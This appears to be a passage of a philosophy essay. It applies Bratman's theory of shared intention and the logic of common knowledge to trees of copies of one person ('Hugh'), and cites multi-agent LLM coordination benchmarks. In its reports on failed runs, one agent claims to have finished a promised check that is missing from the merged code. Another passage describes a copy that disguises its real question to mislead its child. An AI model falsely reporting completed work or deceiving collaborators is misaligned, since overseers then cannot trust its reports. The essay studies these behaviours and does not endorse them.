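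Bratman rejects the claim that people can intend only their own actions. *Two Objections to Bratman* gives the example of intending that one's son tidy his room. This doesn't answer Velleman's objection, however, because a parent with enough authority may be able to settle whether the room gets tidied. Velleman accepts that a boss or a commanding officer can intend what "we" will do, but he sees a difficulty when the people involved are equals.

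Bratman's reply to the difficulty uses persistence interdependence. If I know that you will go on intending our trip as long as I do, and that our two intentions will normally get us to Boston, then I can be confident that we will go if I continue to intend it. You can be equally confident for the same reason, and neither of us has taken over the other's decision. *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* explains that the two intentions together settle whether we go, so it can't be true both that mine settles it alone and that yours then has nothing to settle. Velleman was convinced. He left the objection in print because Bratman had quoted it, but added a footnote saying that Bratman had refuted it.

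### Predicting a copy of oneself

This reply doesn't work for the weak tree, because its intentions aren't interdependent. But a parent knows its child extraordinarily well, so prediction might give it the confidence that comes from interdependence in Bratman's account.

Roth considers whether prediction can serve as a general answer to Velleman. I can intend to get a tan at the beach this afternoon without controlling the weather, as long as I can reasonably predict sunshine. Perhaps I can likewise intend that we do something together if I can predict that you will intend it too. Roth objects that to rely on your intention, I have to believe that it will be effective. It will be effective only if I do my part, so I also have to predict that I will intend to do my part, which leaves me nothing to decide.

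He acknowledges that Bratman's own version avoids this, because it requires only the conditional belief that if I intend that we go, you will too. My view of the situation is still lopsided, because I see myself as settling the matter but can't see you as settling it in the same way while I am still deciding. Roth says this doesn't refute Bratman.

A parent in the tree needs only the conditional belief. The root believes that if it asks where they should stay, the copy will try to find out, and it has excellent grounds for this because it knows what it would do with the same question. The root doesn't have to predict its own decision, because it has already decided by the time there is a child to rely on. The child can be confident too, because its parent's intention is in storage and can't change. If the child produces an answer, a parent who wants it will almost certainly be there to read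 it.

Parent and child can therefore each intend that the two of them get the question answered, so Velleman's objection doesn't stop them from meeting Bratman's first condition. But neither one's confidence depends on the other responding to what it does. The root is confident because it decides whether there will be a lodging copy, sets that copy's task, and knows how the copy will react. This looks like what Bratman calls a special asymmetric case, in which one person can intend another's action because he controls it. The child has no comparable power over the parent.

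The control is gentle, because a copy of Hugh would probably have set itself the same task, which few employees would do. But the root could predict a copy it was tricking just as well as one it was helping. The lodging copy that hid its price comparison in a puzzle also correctly predicted what its child would do.

Roth's own theory leaves more room for the pair to count as acting together. Suppose it is your birthday, so you get to choose the restaurant, and you decide that we will eat Indian food. Your decision settles what I do, much as my own decision would. Roth thinks this authority is compatible with acting together if either of us can reopen the decision for a good reason, such as finding that the restaurant has closed, and if each of us gets to settle some things for both, as I do if I choose how we get there.

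The root and the lodging copy partly fit this description. The root limits the travellers' lodging budget to $450, and the copy chooses the hotel that the rest of the trip must fit around. If every room costs more than the limit, the copy can report that instead. But the root can discard the hotel and ask someone else, and the copy that chose it will never find out.

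## Check whether the subplans mesh

The root may have to discard a good hotel because it doesn't suit the rest of the trip. Bratman's third building block requires each participant to intend that their subplans mesh, or fit together in this way. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* quotes a passage in which he adds that when people who share an intention find that their plans conflict, they will normally adjust one or both, perhaps after bargaining, until they can carry out both.

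Plans can also fit because somebody else made them fit. A foreman might buy green paint and tell each of two painters which wall to do. The house ends up green, but if one painter saw the other opening a tin of purple, he might carry on with his own wall. If he would, he is no closer to meeting Bratman's condition than the painters who bought the same green paint by chance.

Bratman also requires mutual responsiveness, meaning that each participant responds to the other's intentions and actions in ways that track what they intend to do together. A painter is responsive in this way if he moves his ladder because his partner needs to reach the wall, but not if he moves it to get away from his partner's singing, even if the ladder ends up in the same place.

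### Three plans for $1,320

Suppose the root limited lodging to $450 but set no other limits, and its three children reply with these plans:

| | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | $640 | Arrives on Friday at 22:00 |
| Lodging | $420 | Three nights from Friday |
| Programme | $260 | Starts on Friday at 15:00 |

Each plan is affordable alone, but together they cost 640 + 420 + 260 = $1,320, which is $120 too much. The programme also starts seven hours before the travellers arrive.

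The travel and programme copies would discover the timing problem as soon as they compared plans. But copies that checked their costs two at a time would miss the overspending, because any two of the plans together cost less than $1,200. Travel and lodging come to $1,060, travel and programme to $900, and lodging and programme to $680. So a group's plans can fail to mesh even when every pair is affordable, which can't happen with only two participants.

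In the weak tree, siblings can't compare plans, so only a copy that hears from both branches can notice a clash between them. When two leaves have the same parent, the parent can notice it. But the nine leaves form 36 pairs, and 27 of those pairs have different parents, so only the root could notice a clash between them. The root sees only what the copies in the middle report. If the hotel's reception closes at 21:00 and the lodging copy leaves this out of its answer, the root can't know that the travellers will find the door locked.

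### Repair by the root

The root wakes, adds up the costs and sees both problems. The three copies no longer exist, so it can't ask them to reconsider and has to decide itself which plan to change. Suppose it keeps the flight and the hotel and asks a new copy, "What could two people do in Boston from Saturday morning for no more than $140?" If the copy finds something, the trip costs at most 640 + 420 + 140 = $1,200 and nothing starts before the travellers arrive. The new copy consults three leaves of its own, which brings the tree to 17 copies and up to 255 minutes of work.

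The root may have changed the wrong plan. Perhaps an afternoon flight cost the same as the late one, and the travel copy preferred the late one for its legroom. The root can't know this unless the travel copy mentioned it, and a new travel copy with three leaves would take another 60 minutes of work to find out.

It could avoid some of these repairs by setting limits in its first questions, such as $620 for travel, $450 for lodging and $130 for a programme that starts on Saturday. Any three answers within these limits would fit the budget. But if the cheapest flight cost $640 and the lodging copy left $30 unspent, the travel copy would report failure even though the unspent money would cover the extra $20.

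The root makes the subplans fit together, whether it sets limits beforehand or repairs the plans afterwards. The new programme copy stays below $140 because its question includes that limit. It has no information about the flight and the hotel that made the limit necessary.

A child in the weak tree can still show some of the attitude Bratman wants. The lodging copy might guess that other copies are spending the same money and write, "The hotel costs $420. If money is short, a room nearby costs $330, and you can cancel either until Thursday." This allows for plans the copy hasn't seen, and Hugh could make such answers a standing policy. All thirteen copies might then intend, in general terms, that their plans fit. But they still couldn't adjust to one another, because no copy learns what its siblings chose.

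A parent and its child do adjust to each other a little. The child plans within the spending limit in the parent's question, and if it reports that it found nothing for $450, the parent can raise the limit. But the parent has to send the new limit to a different copy, so the original two each respond to the other only once.

### Siblings who can bargain

In a strong tree with shared memory, a running total would at least prevent the overspending. If the travel copy enters $640 and the lodging copy $420, the programme copy sees that it has $140 left. If the memory also holds the arrival time, the programme copy will plan nothing for Friday afternoon. But if the travel copy goes last, the programme copy might take $260 and the lodging copy $420, leaving $520 for travel, which may not cover a flight. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong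 and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in groups of language models, where the resulting plan can depend on which agent proposes first.

A running total also leaves the adjusting to whichever copy comes last. If the copies have references to one another, they can bargain instead. The programme copy asks whether the travellers could arrive by 14:00, and the travel copy replies that the only earlier flight costs $90 more. So the programme copy gives up Friday, saving $30, and the lodging copy then offers to switch to the $330 room, saving another $90. The trip now costs 640 + 330 + 230 = $1,200, and two copies have changed their plans because of what they learned from the others.

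This plan gives the travellers a worse room and more to do, so it isn't obviously better than the root's. It bears on Bratman's condition because the copies who made the plans also made them fit together.

But the lodging copy needs a reason to give up its hotel. The root asked for somewhere to stay for no more than $450, and the copy found it. If it cares only about that request, the programme copy's shortage of money gives it no reason to switch. If it intends that they plan the whole trip for $1,200, its hotel contributes to the shortage, and the ordinary pressure to keep its plans coherent gives it a reason to switch, just as the traveller had a reason to help with the luggage. Exchanging messages uses up some of the siblings' 15 minutes and lets them adjust their plans, but it doesn't give them a reason to. For that, each copy has to know about the trip and intend that they plan it.

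### Kate and Dan make dinner

In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, the computer scientists Grosz and Kraus (1996) formally describe what people who plan together need to know about each other's plans. In their example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, but they can't both use one pan at the same time. So each has to watch for such conflicts while deciding how to cook, and tell the other about any possible problem. Both need to know how they will make the dessert, since they are making it together.

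The $1,200 is like the pan. To find both clashes, the copies would need to share only five figures: the three costs, the arrival time and the programme's start time.

The model, called SharedPlans, builds on Martha Pollack's account of one person's plan. On her account, when Dan plans to make lasagne,

1. he believes that certain steps would amount to making it,
2. he believes that he can do each step,
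3. he intends to do each step, and
4. he intends to make lasagne by doing them.

An earlier version of SharedPlans extended this to pairs, but it did not account for a participant's commitment to the success of a partner's actions. Grosz and Kraus therefore distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Dan intends to make the lasagne, and he also intends that Kate's appetiser turn out well. The second intention gives him a reason to help if she gets stuck and to leave her the pan when she needs it. Stoutland regards this kind of intention as merely technical, but it has a definite role in SharedPlans because working together involves more than avoiding conflicts.

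The model also allows for incomplete plans. For example, Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe. Grosz and Kraus say that the model has the features required by Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity, a demanding kind of acting together.

SharedPlans also lets people contract out part of a plan. When Kate services her car, for example, she might pay a mechanic to change the oil. The mechanic can do this well without knowing what else she plans to do to the car, and Kate has to make sure the oil change fits with the rest.

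A question in the weak tree is much like the oil change. The root has a plan for producing the travel advice and contracts out three parts of it to other copies, each of which contracts out three more. On this description, the tree is one copy's individual plan carried out through twelve contracts.

Groups can contract out work too, so the strong tree may contain both sharers and contractors. If the root tells its three children about the trip and lets them bargain, those four copies may share a plan while the nine leaves remain contractors. The leaf that looks up a room price would no more take part in the shared plan than the mechanic takes part in Kate's. Someone who asks whether "the copies" share an intention may therefore need to say which copies they mean.

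### Plans that fit and still fail

A joint activity can fail even when everyone can carry out their plans. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes agents who counted every YouTube view three times, which did nothing for revenue. If a million views bring in $2,000 from advertisers, the count rises to three million but the revenue stays at $2,000, because nobody has watched anything more. This is a failure of responsiveness to the other agents' purpose rather than strictly a failure of mesh, since the agents who tripled the count didn't stop those who had proposed more views from doing what they planned.

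A misleading number could also hide a real clash in the Boston tree. Suppose the lodging copy answers "$140", meaning the price per night. The root, the only copy in a position to notice the clash, takes this as the price of the whole stay. It adds $640 + $140 + $260 = $1,040, concludes that the trip is affordable, and approves plans that cost $1,320.

When researchers measure fit and success separately, some models score higher on fit and others on success. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan for several agents in simulated physical tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's plans followed the coordination rules in 96.3% of runs but succeeded in only 78.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5's plans succeeded in 63.1% of runs but followed the rules in only 47.2%, so some must have succeeded despite breaking the rules. Whether a trip succeeds is therefore weak evidence of how well the copies coordinated.

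### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make their work fit together. Its 652 tasks came from 12 open-source software projects. In each task, two agents running the same model had to add different features to the same program. The researchers had checked that the features could work together, but the researchers' own separate solutions for the two features conflicted in 77.3% of tasks, so the agents usually needed to coordinate. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked in its own copy of the program, but the two could message each other at any time. Afterwards the researchers merged the agents' code and ran the tests for both features.

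This is close to a strong tree with two siblings, except that no parent checks the combined result. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. Khatua and colleagues call this the curse of coordination. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

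Like copies of Hugh, two agents running the same model start from the same state, yet their plans often failed to mesh. Copies of Hugh might do better, but a shared starting state is not enough to make plans mesh.

For most of the models, pairs that could message each other had fewer merge conflicts, which occur when both agents change the same lines. When agents described a plan in their first turn, 29.4% of attempts had such a conflict, compared with 51.5% when they didn't. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but this did not significantly increase their success. In one failed attempt, the two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

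Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts to see why they failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it weren't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when a direct question got no answer.

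Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined a wider range of work. They analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems and distinguished 14 kinds of failure. Some of these involve misalignment between agents, as when one ignores what another has told it. Others, such as stopping too early, could just as easily happen to an agent working alone. So a high failure rate in a group of agents doesn't show how often their plans clashed. Bratman's conditions separate some of the cases:

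| Failure | Could the agents carry out all their plans together? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents rewrite the same lines | No | Mesh |
| The code merges but relies on incompatible values | No | Mesh, although the merge hides the clash |
| An agent hears the other's plan and ignores it | Often not | Responsiveness, so any clash remains |
| An agent doesn't do what it promised | Perhaps | A lasting intention, or the ability to carry it out |
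| Agents count every view three times | Yes | Responsiveness to the purpose |
| An agent stops too early | Perhaps | A finished piece of work |

### Supervisors, schedules and rules

Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Shepherd*, reproduced the curse of coordination. On 479 pairs of features, one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent working alone succeeded 57.2% of the time, and two that could message each other succeeded 28.8% of the time. The researchers then had a stronger model watch everything both agents did. It could send either agent advice, restart one from the point the other had reached, or stop one that was stuck. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the supervisor, the pairs succeeded 45.3% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.7, they succeeded 54.7% of the time, which closed 91% of the gap between unsupervised pairs and the single agent. The pairs supervised by Opus took 24.2 minutes on average, compared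 with 19.8 for unsupervised pairs and 28.4 for the single agent.

The supervisor could see both agents' work directly, whereas each agent knew only what the other chose to report. It was also a more capable model than either agent, so some of the gain may have come from better programming advice. Its position resembles the root's, except that it can step in before the agents have finished. The supervisor makes the agents' plans fit, so the higher success rate doesn't show that either agent intends them to fit.

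An overseer can also do the work in advance, as the root does when it sets limits. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested this with a mistake similar to the confusion over the $140. One agent changed a program's stored invoice amounts from dollars to cents, while another wrote code that totalled invoices in the old format. Their work merged without a conflict, but the total was wrong. In some runs the second agent got no warning, in others it got a vague message that a teammate might be editing the file, and in others a planning program told it beforehand exactly what would change.

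With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 attempts with a plan succeeded, and none did with the vague warning or with no warning. Plans also worked in all five attempts with GPT-5-Codex and three of five with Claude Haiku 4.5. But the plan contained far more information than the warning, so these runs don't show how much of the benefit came from getting the information early. Muku's simulations give more evidence about timing. A warning worked as well as a plan when tasks followed one another, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after they had made the conflicting changes.

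More recent pairs have largely escaped the penalty for working together. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents turn recurring problems into rules. For example, if one agent's changes to a shared part of the program keep breaking the others' code, an agent can propose that somebody review every such change. Once the group approves the rule, the software that selects the agents' actions enforces it. Pairs using Relic succeeded on 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks (79.1%), after Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks as broken. On 47 tasks where everyone used the same model, the Relic pair solved 28, a single agent 26 and an ordinary pair 13. A lead of two tasks is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but the Relic pair no longer did much worse than a single agent, as the ordinary pair did.

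Results outside programming are also more favourable. In the simulated physical environments of *MECoBench* (2026), most models did better with a second agent than alone, and weak and mid-range models gained the most.

Rules like Relic's come closer to Bratman's condition than a supervisor's instructions do, because the agents who ran into the trouble propose them. They can also help agents who don't remember the trouble, such as a new copy in the tree. Du and colleagues gave the rules to fresh agents working on a new product and scored how correctly the resulting software behaved. The agents scored 25.4% without any inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Enforcement can keep an agent's plan in line whatever the agent intends, but an agent that only reads a rule has to apply it itself, as a copy of Hugh would with one of his standing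 policies. Reading alone produced more than half of the improvement.

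## Check for common knowledge

A rule that every agent has read is most useful when each agent can count on the others having read it too. Bratman's last building block is this kind of openness about intentions. Two travellers could each intend that they go to Boston together, and make plans that happen to fit, without either knowing what the other intends. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* quotes the reason Bratman's 2014 book gives for excluding such cases. People who share an intention normally go on to plan together how to carry it out, so they have to be able to think about the fact that they share it.

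In that book Bratman required common knowledge, a technical condition that is much stronger than it sounds. By 2022 he required only that the facts be largely out in the open. The tree comes much closer to meeting the later condition than the earlier one.

### Everyone knows that everyone knows

The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define common knowledge in steps. If *p* is some fact,

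E¹*p* = everyone knows *p*

Eᵏ⁺¹*p* = everyone knows Eᵏ*p*

C*p* = E¹*p* and E²*p* and E³*p*, and so on without end

A puzzle about muddy children shows why the higher steps matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and this time both say yes. Alice has reasoned that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known straight away that he was the muddy one. Bob has reasoned the same way about her.

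Without the father's announcement, they would have gone on saying no however often he asked. Both knew there was mud, but Alice didn't know that Bob knew, because her own forehead might have been clean. She learned that he knew when they heard the announcement together. It would not have helped if the father had told each child privately.

An endless chain can seem too much for a finite mind because each participant would have to learn infinitely many new facts, a worry described in *Common knowledge revisited*. In *Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) doesn't find this objection powerful, because people easily believe infinitely many things. For example, he believes, for every number *n*, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times.

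Halpern and Moses also give a definition without an endless list. Common knowledge of *p* is a state X in which everyone knows both that *p* and that X holds:

X = E(*p* and X)

Mathematicians call a solution to such an equation a fixed point. This equation has several, including a useless one in which X is a contradiction, so Halpern and Moses choose the greatest, the one that every other solution implies. This definition seems closer to what happens to the children. They enter a single situation that includes everyone's awareness of it, rather than learning infinitely many facts one after another.

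The philosopher David Lewis explained how people get into such a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits his 1969 book *Convention* with the first full philosophical analysis of the idea. Lewis's explanation starts from a public basis, and an example by the philosopher Jane Heal supplies one. You and I are having dinner when a loud quarrel begins at the next table, and you catch my eye and grimace. The basis is the shouting, which we can both hear. It makes the quarrel common knowledge if four things are true:

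1. Each of us has reason to believe that the shouting is going on.
2. Each of us has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe this.
3. The shouting gives each of us reason to believe that there is a quarrel.
4. Each of us has reason to believe that the other would draw the same conclusions from the shouting.

I hear shouting and conclude that there is a quarrel. I can tell that you hear it too, and you reason as I do, so I have reason to believe that you have reason to believe there is a quarrel. You can reason about me in the same way, and I have reason to believe that too. These steps can continue indefinitely, but Lewis wrote about reasons to believe rather than beliefs, so nobody has to work through many of them.

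Heal contrasts the quarrel with a case in which I drop a piece of potato on the table and try to retrieve it unnoticed. You notice but pretend you haven't. We both know about the potato, but it isn't out in the open between us.

### Two generals and a messenger

The best-known result about common knowledge concerns two generals camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, and whichever attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy might capture. One general sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. But he doesn't know it arrived, so he won't attack until he hears back. The other general sends a reply, but she doesn't know whether it got through, and she knows he won't attack without it.

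No number of replies is enough. Suppose some number were. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the attack is safe only if the recipient attacks even if the message doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn, so the generals could attack safely without sending any, but they had no plan to do that.

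Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. They also proved that when messages may fail to arrive, exchanging them can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without any messages. Two people who can see the same reliable clock still have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, because that knowledge doesn't depend on messages.

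Real generals would probably attack after a few replies, and probably be right to. Lederman (2017) argues in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* that the usual models wrongly rule this out because they assume common knowledge that both generals are rational. Halpern and Moses themselves note that the generals can make a joint attack very likely if most messages get through.

This result doesn't rule out common knowledge among the tree's copies, because HCH is defined so that the machine delivers every question and answer perfectly. The lodging copy never has to wonder whether its recommendation got lost. The result would matter for a real system in which calls to a model sometimes fail.

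But perfect delivery isn't always enough. Halpern and Moses describe two robots, R2 and D2, who know that every message arrives either at once or after a fixed delay. If the delay is one minute and R2 sends a message at noon, R2 can't be sure that D2 has it until 12:01. If D2 received it at 12:01, D2 can't rule out that R2 had only just sent it, so D2 can't be sure that R2 is sure until 12:02. So R2 has to wait until 12:02 to know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has the message. Each further round takes another minute, so a copy with 15 minutes would get through 15 rounds of an endless series.

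The robots can't reach common knowledge because they are uncertain about timing, not because messages are slow. If every message took exactly a minute, they would have common knowledge at 12:01. They would also have it by then if they shared a clock and R2 wrote the time on the message. A fact becomes common knowledge for everyone at the same moment or not at all, so the participants need some way to change their states of mind simultaneously.

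### One question and one answer

The weak tree provides such a way, because the machine freezes a parent while its child works. Suppose the root asks where the travellers should stay, and the lodging copy recommends a hotel. Hugh remembers that the machine passes on every word, freezes the asker the moment the new copy starts, and wakes the asker the moment that copy replies and ends. The root keeps its knowledge while frozen, just as it keeps its intentions.

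| Stage | The root | The lodging copy |
|---|---|---|
| The root finishes writing | Knows the question and that a copy will read it | Does not exist yet |
| The copy reads the question | Frozen, but knows that the copy has the question | Knows the question and that the root knows it |
| The copy chooses the hotel | Frozen, and knows nothing about the hotel | Knows its choice and that the root does not know it yet |
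| The copy replies | Wakes, and learns what the copy chose | No longer exists |

While the copy works, the root's question is common knowledge between the two, even on the strict definition. Both know what the root asked. The copy knows that the root knows, because the root wrote the question. When the root froze, it knew that a copy would read the question, and the copy knows that the root knew this, because both remember how the machine works. Every further level of knowledge follows in the same way.

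This depends on the copy running for exactly as long as the root is paused. If the root asks its three children at the same time, it stays paused until the slowest replies, and the lodging copy may finish early. The root then no longer knows that the lodging copy is still running, so it can't know that the copy knows anything. An unpredictable delay before the copy starts would cause the same problem as the robots' uncertain minute.

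The lodging copy's answer never becomes common knowledge, because the copy is gone by the time the root hears of the hotel, so they never both know about it at the same time. On waking, the root does know that the copy knew which hotel it had chosen and expected the root to find out. The copy, in turn, expected the root to realise all this. But each step in this chain is true only of the past or the future.

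The recommendation meets Halpern and Moses's definition of *eventual* common knowledge. Each participant at some time knows both the fact and that it is eventual common knowledge, though they may never know this at the same time. This is enough for the root to use the recommendation, since the copy doesn't have to do anything more, but not enough for the two of them to change the plan together.

It also leaves no way to repair a misunderstanding. Psychologists have argued that a speaker who uses a phrase like "the president" assumes common knowledge of who that is. The lodging copy made the same assumption about "the hotel by the station," but there were two such hotels. In a conversation, the listener would look puzzled and the speaker would add the name.

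### What the copies know from the start

The copies don't have to learn everything from messages. Halpern and Moses mention two ways for a group to get common knowledge, which they take from Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. One is to be present together when something happens, as the children were when their father spoke. The other is to belong to the same community. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and each can assume without asking that the others know it too. For a network of computers, the equivalent is information loaded into each machine before it joins.

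Hugh's snapshot is information of this kind. If Hugh knows that museums often close on Mondays, all thirteen copies know it. Whether each copy knows that the others know this depends on whether it knows that it is a copy.

Suppose first that Hugh has never heard of the machine. The copy that gets a question about museum tickets thinks it is the only Hugh and that a stranger is asking. Every copy knows about Mondays, but no copy knows that another copy does, because none believes there are others. The chain stops after its first step, even though the thirteen minds began identical.

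A parent could fix this for its children by writing "You are a copy of me" at the top of each question, but that resembles the father taking each child aside. Lederman discusses a similar case by the philosopher Daniel Greco. A professor asks each of her students to write down the name of an American state other than the one they are in, and pays them if they all choose the same one. If she tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, everyone has an obvious choice. If she whispers it to each student and says she is telling nobody else, they all know about Maine but none can count on the others knowing. Likewise, a lodging copy that reads "You are a copy of me" can't tell whether the travel copy has read the same thing.

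Suppose instead that Hugh learned how the machine works before the snapshot. The museum copy then remembers that every copy starts from one stored state, so it can conclude that all the others know about Mondays, that they can conclude the same about it, and so on. The memory of how the machine works is also in the snapshot, so each copy can conclude that the others have that memory too. The state X in Halpern and Moses's equation refers to itself in the same way.

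This is also an unusually good public basis by Lewis's standards. Two diners have to assume they would draw the same conclusions from the shouting. Copies have the same mind, so each has very strong grounds for thinking the others would reason as it does. Each copy must also know where the shared memories stop. With the earlier snapshot, for example, only the root remembers reading the request.

Under Halpern and Moses's definition, even a Hugh who had never heard of the machine might have common knowledge of how it works. They count an agent as knowing whatever is true in every situation that fits what it has observed, whether or not the agent has ever thought about it. A system's rules hold in every situation the system can be in, so all its members automatically know them. This definition helps engineers prove what a network can't do. But Bratman's conditions require knowledge that participants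 can use to plan together, and a copy that thinks it is the only Hugh can't plan with anyone.

Even copies that understand the machine know only how the others *began*. All thirteen may have started with Hugh's policy of answering questions in a certain way, and this can be common knowledge among them. But the travel copy can't know at minute ten whether the lodging copy is still trying, though it can be fairly confident if it remembers that Hugh rarely gives up.

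Siblings also can't know what the others have learned. When the three plans came to $1,320, no child knew that the trip was too expensive, although someone with all three answers could have worked it out. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. They distinguish *discovering* such a fact, so that at least one member knows it, from *publishing* it, so that it becomes common knowledge. The weak tree is good at discovery because answers travel up to the root, which can add up the costs. But nobody tells the travel copy that its flight was part of an overspend.

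### Out in the open

Bratman's 2022 wording is less demanding in three ways. The building blocks have to be out in the open only "to a large extent", so something may remain hidden. They have to be accessible to each participant, so a traveller could find out what her companion intends but may never have thought about it. And he doesn't mention any chain. He does require that participants have access to each other's attitudes through evidence, so a lucky guess wouldn't count.

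Copies have evidence about one another even though they don't see one another's faces or overhear one another on the phone. The lodging copy can read the question, and an honest request for a place to stay is good evidence that somebody wants an answer and means to use it. The copy can also examine its own mind. If it finds that it is committed to Hugh's policy, and knows that the others began in the same state, it has evidence about their commitment, and this way of learning about others is more reliable than most.

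This kind of evidence can mislead. When the lodging copy disguised its price comparison as a number puzzle, its child had the question and all of Hugh's memories but still didn't know what its parent was trying to find out. You can know someone's starting point without knowing what they have decided since. If Hugh remembers playing such tricks, his copies have less reason to take any question at face value.

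Nobody has misled the leaf that prices the Harbour Hotel, but it has no evidence about the trip. It could guess that the larger question concerns a holiday, a business meeting or a survey of hotel prices, but it couldn't tell which. The leaf therefore fails even the weaker requirement that the facts be accessible to it.

### Whether acting together requires it

Some philosophers think that Bratman should never have included common knowledge. In *Common knowledge and reductionism about shared agency*, Blomberg (2016) addresses reductionists, who, like Bratman, explain acting together by the ordinary attitudes of individuals. Most of them include the condition, but Blomberg says they have usually taken it for granted. He holds that even without common knowledge, people can be jointly responsible for what they do and can treat each other as partners rather than as tools.

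Blomberg considers three arguments that might support the condition. He thinks two fail, and the third is intuitively compelling but needs premises that a reductionist can't use. In *An account of Boeschian cooperative behaviour*, he puts this as a dilemma. Either common knowledge is unnecessary, or reductionists have failed to explain what they set out to explain.

The tree somewhat supports his point about partners and tools. The parent that set the number puzzle could make the trick common knowledge by announcing it to its child, but the parent would still be using the child. Bratman's interlocking condition already rules this out without requiring common knowledge.

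Ludwig objects that if the interlocking intentions are sufficient by themselves, adding common knowledge produces another set of sufficient conditions, but so would adding that everyone wears an orange hat. He accepts that common knowledge is more closely connected to the intentions than hats are, because it helps the members of a group deliberate together about how to carry them out.

This is close to Bratman's own reason for the condition, and it is the best reply to both critics. Kate's plan for dinner depends on what she knows about Dan's, which depends on what he knows about hers. If she doesn't know that he intends to make dinner with her, she can't ask him when he will need the pan. But this argument supports requiring only as much knowledge as the planning uses. Kate needs to know Dan's plan, and it helps if Dan knows that she does, but it is hard to think of a dinner that would require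 fifty levels of such knowledge.

Few people could follow fifty steps in any case, and Hugh's copies would be no better at it than Hugh. Lederman cites experiments in which people who heard a story with six layers of "he thought that she believed" did no better than chance at remembering who thought what.

In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman goes further and argues that people may never have common knowledge of anything. He imagines two contestants in a game show, Roman and Columba, who are perfect reasoners with ordinary eyesight. They look at a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then at another boat with a 300 cm mast. Each has a button. If the second mast is taller than the first and both press, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, or the second mast is not taller, anyone who pressed pays $100.

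Anyone can see that the second mast is taller. But the same object can look slightly different to two people, and Lederman assumes a variation of 3%. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 0.97 × 300 = 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to him. Each step takes another 3% off, and after 37 steps

0.97³⁷ × 300 ≈ 97 cm

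which is shorter than the first mast. So if the contestants have public information about how much their eyesight varies, they don't have common knowledge that the second mast is taller. They should obviously both press the button all the same.

Lederman thinks Roman and Columba can work out what to do from experience. People generally do their part when it is obvious that everyone would benefit, just as they avoid walking into each other on the pavement. Roman can expect Columba to press because people in such situations do. He needn't consider what she thinks he thinks. If a theory does need layers of knowledge, Lederman suggests a few are enough, perhaps four for the game and as few as two for understanding what someone means in a conversation.

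Some defenders of common knowledge reject the assumption about how things look to different people. Others accept that ordinary people lack common knowledge but say that theories that use it describe ideally rational agents, who can have it. Thomason notes that Lederman focuses on practical decisions rather than what people take for granted in conversation, though Lederman thinks a few layers would be enough there too.

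Hugh's copies escape the argument more easily than Roman and Columba do. The argument depends on neither contestant knowing exactly how the mast looks to the other. Two copies just started from the same snapshot have exactly the same memory of a sailboat, and if they understand the machine, they know their memories match, so the argument has no 3% difference to subtract. Agents who begin as the same person may therefore be among the few who can have common knowledge in the strict sense, at least about what they remember.

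The copies may also have less use for common knowledge. Roman has to rely on how people usually behave, whereas a parent in the tree can predict its child because it knows Hugh. Lederman's argument is convincing about coordination, since a tree can coordinate by prediction. But Bratman wanted openness because people who share an intention discuss how to carry it out, and prediction doesn't replace a discussion in which either side might say something unexpected.

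### Scoring the two trees

Common knowledge has to be about something, so a tree's score depends on the joint activity. It also depends on the earlier conditions, because only what is true can be common knowledge. The intentions in the weak tree don't depend on one another to persist, so it can't be common knowledge that they do. The scores below are for the remaining facts about who intends what, assuming a snapshot from five to nine and a Hugh who understands the machine.

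| Tree and joint activity | Is it common knowledge? | Is it largely out in the open? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tree, all thirteen copies answering by Hugh's policy | That each copy began with the policy, yes; that each still follows it, no | Yes |
| Weak tree, a parent and child getting one question answered | What the parent asked, yes, if their timing matches exactly; whether the child is still trying, no | Mostly, if the question is honest |
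| Weak tree, planning the trip to Boston | No | No |
| Strong tree, the root and its three children planning the trip | Only with messages that reach all four at known times | Yes, if the root tells each child about the trip and the other children |
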